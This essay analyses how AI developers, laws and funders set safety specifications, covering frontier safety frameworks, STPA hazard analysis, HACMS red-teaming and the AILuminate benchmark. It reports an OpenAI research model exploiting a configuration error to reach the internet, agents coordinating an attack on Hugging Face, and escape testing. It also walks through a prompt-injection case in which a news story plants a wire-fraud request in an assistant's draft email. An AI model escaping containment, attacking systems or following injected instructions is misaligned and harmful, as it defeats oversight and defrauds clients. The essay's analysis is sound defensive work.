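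Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all demoted or removed self-copying as a risk threshold. In 2024, Anthropic turned it from a threshold into a prompt for further testing, saying that the levels it had first considered didn't justify stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself, but its second framework left this out. OpenAI said the threat models weren't mature enough. Researchers already had tests for some of these abilities, so difficulty measuring them can't be the whole explanation.

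Anthropic's choice of what to test first is closer to drift. Its threshold for automated research also covers energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess". It also says that AI research probably suits current models and that faster AI progress could bring on all the other dangers. This last point is a good reason to start with AI research even if all the fields were equally easy to measure.

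Anthropic admits that even this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic (2026) reported in February that concluding Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it required judgements "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In July it clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, so a model could do much of the research without crossing it. Anthropic still has to estimate how fast progress would be without AI's help.

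In 2024 Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks. In 2026 it also replaced its lists of controls for future safeguards with a description of what a good argument should establish. An argument can include evidence that no single score captures, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when the company has broken its promise.

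Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework, though this is hard to define, let alone measure. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes this as an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The three companies have not moved consistently towards what they can measure, and they still decide for themselves how much measurability matters.

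### When a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's 2025 framework had put off specifying the safeguards for this level, so the company had to write part of its own test with a very capable product waiting. Two weeks before the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

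Anthropic has loosened the link between thresholds and action. Under the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't commit catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to meet the recommendation but doesn't guarantee that it will.

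Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic does promise to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly in the lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched. OpenAI similarly allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

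GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow. That's fair, but it also means the earlier commitments were weaker than they looked. Outsiders may have relied on them in 2025, but whether Anthropic kept them depended on its view of its competitors in 2026.

Developers have nevertheless delayed advanced models over safety concerns. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet safety standards. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. These decisions count against the view that self-written safety rules are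 purely for show. But OpenAI paused after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, so an incident prompted the pause rather than a capability threshold.

### Safety cases and outside reviewers

The companies are also starting to write safety cases. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines that call for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

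OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass one review before employees use it outside the research environment and another before public release. During research, OpenAI has teams of its own models try to escape their isolated environment. This tests whether the isolation holds, which a written argument might otherwise assume. Before employees get the model, the company also checks whether its monitors can detect unsafe actions. These checks are useful, but OpenAI designs them and decides whether a model has passed.

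Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. It assesses the danger of misaligned models through eight claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Claim 7 is that the "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has considered the right ways for things to go wrong. If this claim is false, a serious hazard could remain even if all the others are true. It gets about two pages, compared with about twelve for the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment hasn't gone unnoticed. Page counts are a crude measure, but developers can more easily write at length about tests they have run than about dangers they may have missed.

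The report also includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model. Anthropic has stricter rules for human reviewers. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, its staff on the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone there, and it can publish its criticisms. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must approve the choice of reviewer. But the policy requires such a review only when Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The trust can request one at other times. A third party also checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe. The audits that Haddon-Cave criticised had the same weakness.

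OpenAI has begun to admit outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols cover the scope of the work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Reviewers get much better access than a published report would give them, but the programme is voluntary, so OpenAI can end it at any time.

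Outsiders comparing companies still depend heavily on what each one discloses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI runs broader tests and works with external testers. It gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic's grade is partly due to its relative transparency, so the index rewards companies for publishing a specification as well as for its contents.

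### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly lets developers decide what their safety specifications contain. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and explain significant changes. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, certain autonomous crimes or cyberattacks, or a model that evades control. These figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the developer chooses the thresholds, the tests and the acceptable level of risk, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following it.

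New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

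Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits' effect will depend on whether auditors may criticise a company's risk thresholds or only check that the company applied them.

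The European Union goes further on content. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Loss of control of an AI system.
- Cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

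| | Published or reported | Fixed content | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Public framework, incident reports | Definition of catastrophic risk | Thresholds, tests, acceptable risk |
| RAISE Act, New York | Public framework, incident reports | Topics the framework must cover | Thresholds, tests, acceptable risk |
| SB 315, Illinois | Independent audits from 2028 | Depends partly on the audits | Probably most thresholds and tests |
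| EU code | Framework and model reports sent to regulators | Four named risks | Thresholds, acceptable risk, many testing details |

The EU code requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, so it may itself encourage some drift. But developers can't leave out a named risk just because it is hard to measure, and have to find some way to assess it.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. A year later, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document that explains how its practices meet the new legal requirements. This document covers the systemic risks in the EU rules, including harmful manipulation. The law therefore put a hazard back into the company's written safety specification. Its inclusion doesn't show how well OpenAI assesses the hazard, and the company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation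 of its approach.

### Do developers know best?

Developers have a reasonable argument for writing their own frameworks, because they know their models better than a regulator does and fixed rules quickly become outdated. Anthropic's record supports the second point, as it published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first version required tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed teams to repeat evaluations instead of improving them. If a law had set that interval, it would probably still be in force.

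The detailed tests, controls and thresholds have aged badly, but the original lists of hazards have held up better. OpenAI tracked model autonomy from 2023 but reclassified most of it as a research topic in 2025. In July 2026, its agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. A law that had kept autonomy on its list of hazards would not have looked out of date.

Tracking alone might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI had foreseen the hazard fairly well but failed to control it. Its 2025 framework had warned that a model able to get around isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The framework called for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment, but these agents were taking part in an evaluation.

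The argument that developers know their own systems best is strongest for designing tests, where details of training and tools matter. It is weaker for deciding how many deaths count as severe or how much risk the public should accept, since building a model gives a company no special knowledge of either. Outsiders can also learn a great deal about a company's systems, as METR did in October 2026 when it was given access and found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

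Some AI developers see a role for outside oversight. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules and a California bill on standards for AI auditors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation and says the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. California can currently penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but the state's SB 53 gives no official the power to reject a framework because its thresholds are too high.

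## Deriving specifications from hazards

Developers can start with the losses they want to prevent, rather than with a property, then work out how the system could cause those losses and write the specification last. Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries often work this way. One of their methods is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases.

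### How STPA works

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe four steps, using the automatic brakes of an airliner as an example:

1. Define the losses, hazards and constraints. A loss is any outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of private data. A state counts as a hazard if it would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings, so a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material is in a hazardous state even if the wind happens to carry the material away from people. Each hazard, reversed, becomes a constraint: "the aircraft comes too close to others" becomes "the aircraft must keep a minimum distance".
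2. Draw the control structure. This is a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back. It includes people and organisations as well as software.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. Analysts consider four ways in which each command could be dangerous. The brakes might not engage on landing, might engage during take-off, might engage too late after touchdown, or might release before the aircraft has slowed down.
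4. Explain how each unsafe action could happen. The cause might be missing feedback, a mistaken requirement, a broken part, or a correct command that nobody carries out. Each cause can lead to further constraints.

Analysts label each constraint with the hazard it addresses, and each hazard with the losses it could lead to, so a hazard with no constraint is easy to spot. When researchers choose a specification freely, nothing comparable shows that a property is missing, which is how IronFleet's server could pass verification without any protection against duplicate requests.

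Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older and more common method, starts from the parts. Analysts list how each part could fail and trace the effects upwards. They then rate each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and combine the ratings into a "risk priority number", as Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) explain in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*.

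FMEA is better suited to problems like a worn valve than to accidents in which nothing breaks. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, its sensors produced a false signal, as they normally did. The software registered this as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A careful FMEA might have included the false signal, but an analyst looking for broken parts could easily have missed it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes a similar point about AI systems, which can work exactly as trained and still lead to hazards.

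### An assistant that reads the news

In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) describe a hypothetical failure at a financial firm. An AI assistant reads client records, market data and outside news, and drafts emails for the firm's managers to check and send. It works well for four months. Then an attacker publishes a news story containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant follows it, adding a request to wire money to the attacker's account in a draft email to a client. A busy manager sends the draft with minor edits, and the client pays before the compliance team notices.

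Kumar and Jha don't carry out an STPA, but their scenario is detailed enough to try one. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, who adapted STPA to a calendar assistant, find losses by listing what each stakeholder values and reversing it. The firm's clients value their money, their privacy and good information, which suggests four hazards:

- H1: An email asks a client for a payment that nobody at the firm intended.
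- H2: An email contains another client's private information.
- H3: An email misreports the news.
- H4: A client hears important news too late.

The attacker isn't on the list because the firm can't control what strangers publish. Attackers belong to the worst-case surroundings.

In the control structure, the compliance team can suspend the assistant, the manager requests and sends emails, and the assistant saves drafts. The diagram already shows that the compliance team may act too late, because it gets its feedback from a daily review and a client can make a payment before the next one.

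| Command | Not given | Given | Given too early or too late | Ended too early or too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant saves a draft | The client hears nothing about important news | The draft contains the attacker's payment request | The draft relies on a story that the publisher later corrects | Not applicable |
| Manager sends the email | An urgent warning stays in the drafts folder | The client receives the payment request | The email goes out before anyone checks a surprising claim | Not applicable |
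| Compliance team suspends the assistant | Other managers get drafts based on the same story | Clients get no updates during a market crash | The client has already paid | The assistant restarts while the story is still in the news feed |

The last step is to explain these actions. The manager might send the payment request because the assistant has been reliable for months, or because nothing in the draft shows which sentences came from the news. The second cause suggests that the email should keep material from the news separate, a constraint that the list of hazards alone wouldn't suggest.

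### What the firm can prove, test or only watch

| Constraint | Hazard | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can save drafts but not send them | H1, H2, H3 | Prove |
| When drafting an email, the assistant can open only that client's records | H2 | Prove |
| Material from the news appears only in a labelled summary | H1 | Prove, after a redesign |
| The summary contains no advice or payment request | H1 | Test |
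| The summary matches the original story | H3 | Test |
| The manager checks each draft properly | H1, H3 | Watch |
| The compliance team catches a false payment request before the client pays | H1 | Watch |
| Clients hear important news in time | H4 | Watch |

The first two constraints are the easiest to prove, and Kumar and Jha's scenario violates neither, because the assistant could only save drafts and leaked nobody's records. A vendor could prove both, truthfully advertise the assistant as formally verified, and still leave the client exposed to the same theft. Starting from hazards therefore doesn't prevent drift if the developer then checks only the constraints that are easiest to prove.

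The third constraint requires a different design. One model would read the news and write the summary, and a second model, which never sees the news, would write the rest of the email. An ordinary program would then combine the two. The drawback is that the second model couldn't explain what the news means for the client's investments.

Kumar and Jha propose a single rule, that news may inform the summary but may not produce recommendations. They call it enforceable, but it seems only partly so. A program can control where text from the news goes, but deciding whether a sentence recommends something requires interpreting it, and a developer can only test how well a model does that.

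Doshi and colleagues show what a proof in this area might look like. In their example, a calendar assistant moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and accidentally tells a colleague what the appointment is for. They turn "don't reveal private information" into the rule that no email may include data marked as private from its recipient. They want a separate program to intercept every action and enforce such rules. It would always block some actions, require some, allow some, and refer others to the user.

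They then built a formal model of the system and had a tool search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The tool quickly found a leak without the rules but none with them, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. This is encouraging, but the search covered a model rather than working software. It also relied on correct privacy labels, so the rule permits the leak if somebody marks the appointment as public.

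To check the constraints it can only test, the firm could plant instructions in 1,000 news stories and count how many get through. If none do, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 similar attacks would succeed. But real attackers may try something quite different, and may need to succeed only once.

The remaining constraints depend on how people behave over months of use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring, for example, the delay between an alert and a response, and the amount of AI-written work per reviewer. The firm could also occasionally put a draft with an obvious mistake in a manager's queue to see whether the manager catches it.

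Some residual hazards would remain even if all eight constraints held:

- The news story is false, and the assistant summarises it accurately.
- A planted story is so one-sided that the client sells an investment, although the summary recommends nothing.
- Someone has put false payment details into the client's own records, which the assistant trusts.
- Many managers send similar summaries at once, and their clients all sell together.

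The firm should publish this list next to its proofs and test results. It takes up little space, yet most of the benchmark papers in Yu and colleagues' review didn't list the risks they had left out.

### Ranking by severity and exposure

A firm can't deal with every hazard at once, so engineers usually rank hazards by severity and likelihood. Suppose the assistant misreports the news in 1 draft in 100, at an average cost of $50, and passes on a false payment request in 1 draft in 100,000, at a cost of $500,000. The expected loss per draft is $0.50 for misreporting and $5 for false requests, so false requests deserve more attention even though they are a thousand times rarer.

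Yu and colleagues, who want benchmarks to rank failures in a similar way, start by multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

expected failures = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using request frequencies from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Their main table exchanges the refusal rates and final results for sexual and violent content, which makes violence look like the more frequent problem. Their appendix has the right figures, and the frequencies match WildChat's. The corrected results are:

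| Type of content | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Expected failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |

The refusal rates are fairly similar, but the expected failures differ by a factor of about a thousand. Self-harm ranks last, but this ranking would be a poor guide to priorities because a bad answer to a suicidal person could contribute to a death. Multiplying expected failures by severity could correct this. A self-harm failure would have to be about a thousand times as harmful as a sexual-content failure for the two to rank equally.

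The ranking also depends on whose conversations the developer counts, so a developer who picks the data can influence which hazard comes first. WildChat's users had a free chatbot and agreed to have their messages published, and some of them wanted explicit fiction. The WildChat paper also reports figures for another collection, ShareGPT, in which only 0.08 percent of the material was sexual and 0.06 percent violent. With those figures, sexual content would lead to fewer than twice as many failures as violence, instead of nearly ten times as many. *ShareChat* (2025) found that toxicity also differed between chatbots, with an average score of 0.041 for conversations with Claude and 0.009 for those with Perplexity.

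The number of people who use a model can affect its potential harm more than the model's quality does. In a trial benchmark about teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5 percent of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. The team still estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a popular product needs a lower failure rate than one with few users.

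Severity is harder to quantify. For copyright violations, Yu and colleagues multiply a failure rate of 0.6 percent by estimates of how often users try to get around safeguards, how often violations lead to a lawsuit or payment, and a typical award of about $31,600. The result for a platform with 1,000 daily users is roughly $10,000 a year. But the average award is higher than the typical one because a few awards run into millions. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread Yu and colleagues report, the average is about 13 times as high. Any estimate based on typical harm will understate hazards whose worst outcomes are rare and very large.

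### Whether hazard analysis finds more

The best controlled evidence comes from a small experiment in which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system, using a different method for each. The third method, fault tree analysis, works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

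| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The first column adds up to 100 percent, so it probably shows how much each method contributed to a combined list rather than how much of a complete list it found. Groups using STPA reported about 36 percent more requirements than those using FMEA, but they took 23 percent longer, so extra time could explain much of the difference. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner didn't weight the requirements by severity. They also had no group that chose requirements freely, the most important comparison for drift.

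Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every evaluation STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at far lower cost. STPA is their own method, and they support the claim mainly with workshop presentations. The students' times also contradict the claim about cost, at least for beginners. A case from Google is more persuasive. Two engineers there spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the engineers found defects, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good return, although it's easier to recognise an important defect after the incident.

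Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to AI companies. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, but didn't have a second team analyse the same system without it. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to analyse a generic company whose AI agents write its code, combining STPA with two related methods. Their findings include:

- The documents name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody who can reduce it.
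- Staff may shut down an agent too late, because the warning or the decision takes too long.
- A new model can arrive before anyone has adjusted the monitoring, which suited the old one.
- Human reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and may end up checking the code against the explanation instead of judging it independently.

Testing a model by itself wouldn't reveal any of these problems, because they concern the people and procedures around it. This is the strongest argument for using hazard analysis on AI. However, Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that the problems occur at any real company. They also discarded two other ideas that turned out to be unrealistic or ordinary software issues.

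*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which may explain why AI developers don't use it more. Language models could help, since much of the work is going through every command in turn. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that creates a blank entry for each command and each of the four ways it could be unsafe, so the model can't skip one without giving a reason. Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system, which is a lot for a person to review.

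Tetteh and colleagues also used the tool to analyse its own design. A strong pair of models identified all eight rules the researchers had written to govern such tools, while a weaker pair identified only three. The researchers warn that such tools can cite safety standards that don't exist and write constraints too vague to test.

### Choosing the losses

Hazard analysis makes the choice of specification more orderly, but somebody still chooses the losses and the boundary of the system. Leveson and Thomas say that managers, regulators or customers may define the losses. Carlucci and colleagues defined theirs from the AI company's point of view and focused on stolen intellectual property and loss of control over the company's own code. They treated deaths and other harms to society as losses for a separate, larger system. This was a sensible way to keep the analysis manageable, but a company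 that did the same could complete every step of STPA without deriving any constraint from harm to the public.

Different analysts would also identify different hazards from the same documents, as Carlucci and colleagues admit. The method lets critics see and dispute the analysts' judgements, but it doesn't remove the need for them.

Rare catastrophes are hard to rank because nobody knows how often to expect them. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings for lack of data, and they point out that a catastrophic loss of control over AI has never happened. That record offers limited reassurance because, by the same rule as in the test of planted news stories, a developer would need about three million independent uses without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million. The count would have to start again with the next model, which might behave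 differently. Aviation partly addresses this problem with its rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, which engineers can apply without knowing how likely the failure is.

STPA probably does uncover some "unknown unknowns" early in development, as Leveson and Thomas say, but analysts still have to imagine where a system will be used. Their handbook describes how rental cars once stopped a ferry service in Washington state. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, as every car does on a moving ferry. An STPA of the device would have included the possibility of it disabling a car nobody was stealing, but only an analyst who thought of ferries would have seen when that might happen.

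## Ways for outsiders to set or test the specification

A company that analyses its own hazards still decides which losses count. Outsiders can take over part of that decision. They can fund work on some properties and not others, attack the finished system, write a shared test, or ask for the specification before the work starts. But outsiders have their own preferences, and they often like measurable results as much as researchers do.

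### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, gives its programme directors considerable freedom. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within an agreed specification, backed by proofs that a separate program could check.

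Dalrymple wanted to show this working in at least one physical setting, such as an electricity grid or a supply chain. The specification would therefore need a world model, and researchers seeking this funding couldn't settle for local robustness.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine learning research. Dalrymple said in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably not have found a suitable team. ARIA then dropped its second call for physical applications. The first round had nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), and ARIA let them finish. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new plan in a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*,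 in May 2026.

| | 2024 plan | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials, 5G networks | Cybersecurity first, physical systems as the tools mature |
| The £18 million | One organisation, to develop machine learning | Tools for writing models, specifications and proofs |
| Route to wider safety | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Making society more resilient, starting with secure software |
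| Acceptable risk | Research on collective deliberation | Research on how affected people can discuss and combine their preferences |

ARIA may have turned to cybersecurity because the danger had grown or because the problem was easier. It had good reasons to worry more about cyberattacks. AI was making them cheaper, and ARIA said that rapid progress had disproved its assumption that developers might keep dangerous dual-use AI from open release. Ammann also thought an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

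Tractability also mattered. Dalrymple said that feedback comes much faster in information technology, and Ammann saw "unusually strong potential to expand what is possible" in cybersecurity. Software is also easier to specify than a clinical trial, because a proof about a program doesn't need a model of patients. Urgency explains why ARIA changed course, but many hazards are urgent, and tractability seems to explain much of why it chose cybersecurity.

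ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), narrows the problem further by covering only attacks that work purely by sending data to a computer. It leaves out phishing, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost comes from attacks that these teams' proofs could not cover. ARIA acknowledges this and argues that removing the attacks that proofs can cover would let defenders concentrate on the rest.

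Applicants propose a first target and harder ones to follow, which ARIA calls a "tractability ladder", and ARIA has to approve each target. Applicants must also publish their specifications and proofs. Because researchers name the harder property in advance, this arrangement meets part of the standard for a genuine stepping stone. But teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify something, which favours targets that give results in that time.

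According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency was backing eight such projects with £22 million by November 2026. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications, so another funder may have to pay for the return to grids and clinical trials.

A funder that changes its mind also hurts researchers. According to the archived calls on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* tooling page, ARIA had funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing bids for the £18 million. Cancelling was probably better than spending the money badly, but people who move into a hard topic for a funder risk the funder moving on. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies nearly the opposite approach for work that is hard to measure, which is to fund it securely for a long time.

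### HACMS and its hired attackers

ARIA's confidence in verified software rests largely on High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe its methods and results in *The HACMS program*. They are hardly neutral, since Kathleen Fisher, who now heads ARIA, led HACMS, but they are frank about the programme's limits.

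DARPA gave professional attackers, the "red team", six weeks with each vehicle before the builders changed anything. They took over a small quadcopter in flight, cut off its operator and flew it themselves. The builders then rewrote most of its software and proved three main properties:

- The software is memory-safe, which blocks many common ways of breaking into a computer.
- It discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
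- Any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motors.

The red team got another six weeks, with the source code and design documents, to disrupt the quadcopter by radio, and failed. DARPA then gave them full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera software. They destroyed the camera application but couldn't get any further, because a small verified operating-system core called seL4 kept the parts separate. The same approach worked on Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team attacked it in flight with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how it flew.

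The builders chose which properties to prove, but the attackers' job was to cause trouble by any permitted means, whether or not it contradicted a proof. They could therefore have exposed a property that the builders had left out. An evaluator who only checks conformance, as in the Windows 2000 certification, is not asked to look for problems outside the specification.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis criticised red-teaming of AI models because people can't try everything. That is much less of a problem when red-teaming is combined with a proof. The proof covers every input for the stated property, so the red team can look for properties that nobody stated.

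DARPA still decided which attacks were permitted. Physical access was out of scope, and the researchers assumed the hardware was correct. An attacker could jam the radio without violating the third property, which covers only messages that arrive.

Disabling the camera may matter more than it sounds. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the Little Bird's camera can guide the aircraft by locking on to a point on the ground for it to circle. In the last phase, the builders added a verified geofence, which keeps the helicopter inside a set area even if a supplier has hidden malicious software in the camera, but doesn't restrict what the helicopter does there.

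Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, identify a more serious gap, which is that a disgruntled employee with valid credentials can send a well-formed but harmful command. For example, other researchers used the popular ArduPilot software to open a drone's parachute while the drone was climbing, contrary to the software's documentation. Another autopilot, PX4, limits a drone's pitch rate to 220 degrees per second by default, but an operator can raise the limit to 1,800. A drone crashed at 221 when two other settings were high.

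HACMS used its own autopilot, but Amorim and colleagues argue that its guarantees wouldn't stop such commands if the protocol allowed them. Their remedy keeps seL4's isolation and adds a monitor that checks commands against written safety rules. This is a fairly good example of a later, harder property building on an earlier proof.

Fisher and colleagues report that seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code, took two person-years to design and write and 11 to prove correct, plus nine to develop the proof tools. After the first 16 months, the quadcopter could do only about 80 percent of its original navigation between GPS waypoints. DARPA has since used the tools on satellites and self-driving trucks, but Amorim and colleagues say that the quadcopter's verified autopilot hasn't been widely adopted.

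ARIA has copied the independent red team but gives it only one week to attack in each cycle, although the team can watch the builders work during the other weeks. Under the call, one red team was to cover three to five projects at once. There are eight projects, so each may get little attention unless ARIA has enlarged the team.

### A hazard list by consensus

A committee can also write a single safety benchmark for chatbots from many companies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents one from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes companies and academics. The benchmark's working group chose the hazards by consensus, and the writers of a collaborative protection profile must also agree. Anyone could join the working group, but most members were researchers and engineers. The contributors included staff of Google and Meta, which make chatbots.

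The group settled on 12 hazard categories, from violent crime and weapons to defamation and specialised advice. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each, and MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers can't train on them. The score S is the percentage of responses that break the rules. The grade depends mostly on how this compares with a reference score:

S* = S / S(reference)

A system is "Very Good" if S* is 0.5 or below, "Good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and "Poor" if it is 3 or above. To set the reference score, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that are small and fairly open and uses the worse of their scores. Most grades therefore compare a system with what the industry has already achieved and aren't based on an estimate of how much harm is acceptable. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, which is 0.1 percent.

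The overall grade also counts every violation equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference score is 2 percent overall and in each category. A chatbot that breaks the rules on 120 of the 12,000 prompts scores 1 percent, which earns "Very Good". If all 120 violations concern weapons, it fails 12 percent of the weapons prompts and gets "Poor" in that category. MLCommons reports both grades, so a careful buyer would notice the difference, but the overall grade is meant for people deciding whether to buy or release a system.

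Ghosh and colleagues are open about what they left out:

- Hazards they call "untestable", such as environmental impact.
- Bias.
- Expert attackers who adapt to a particular model.
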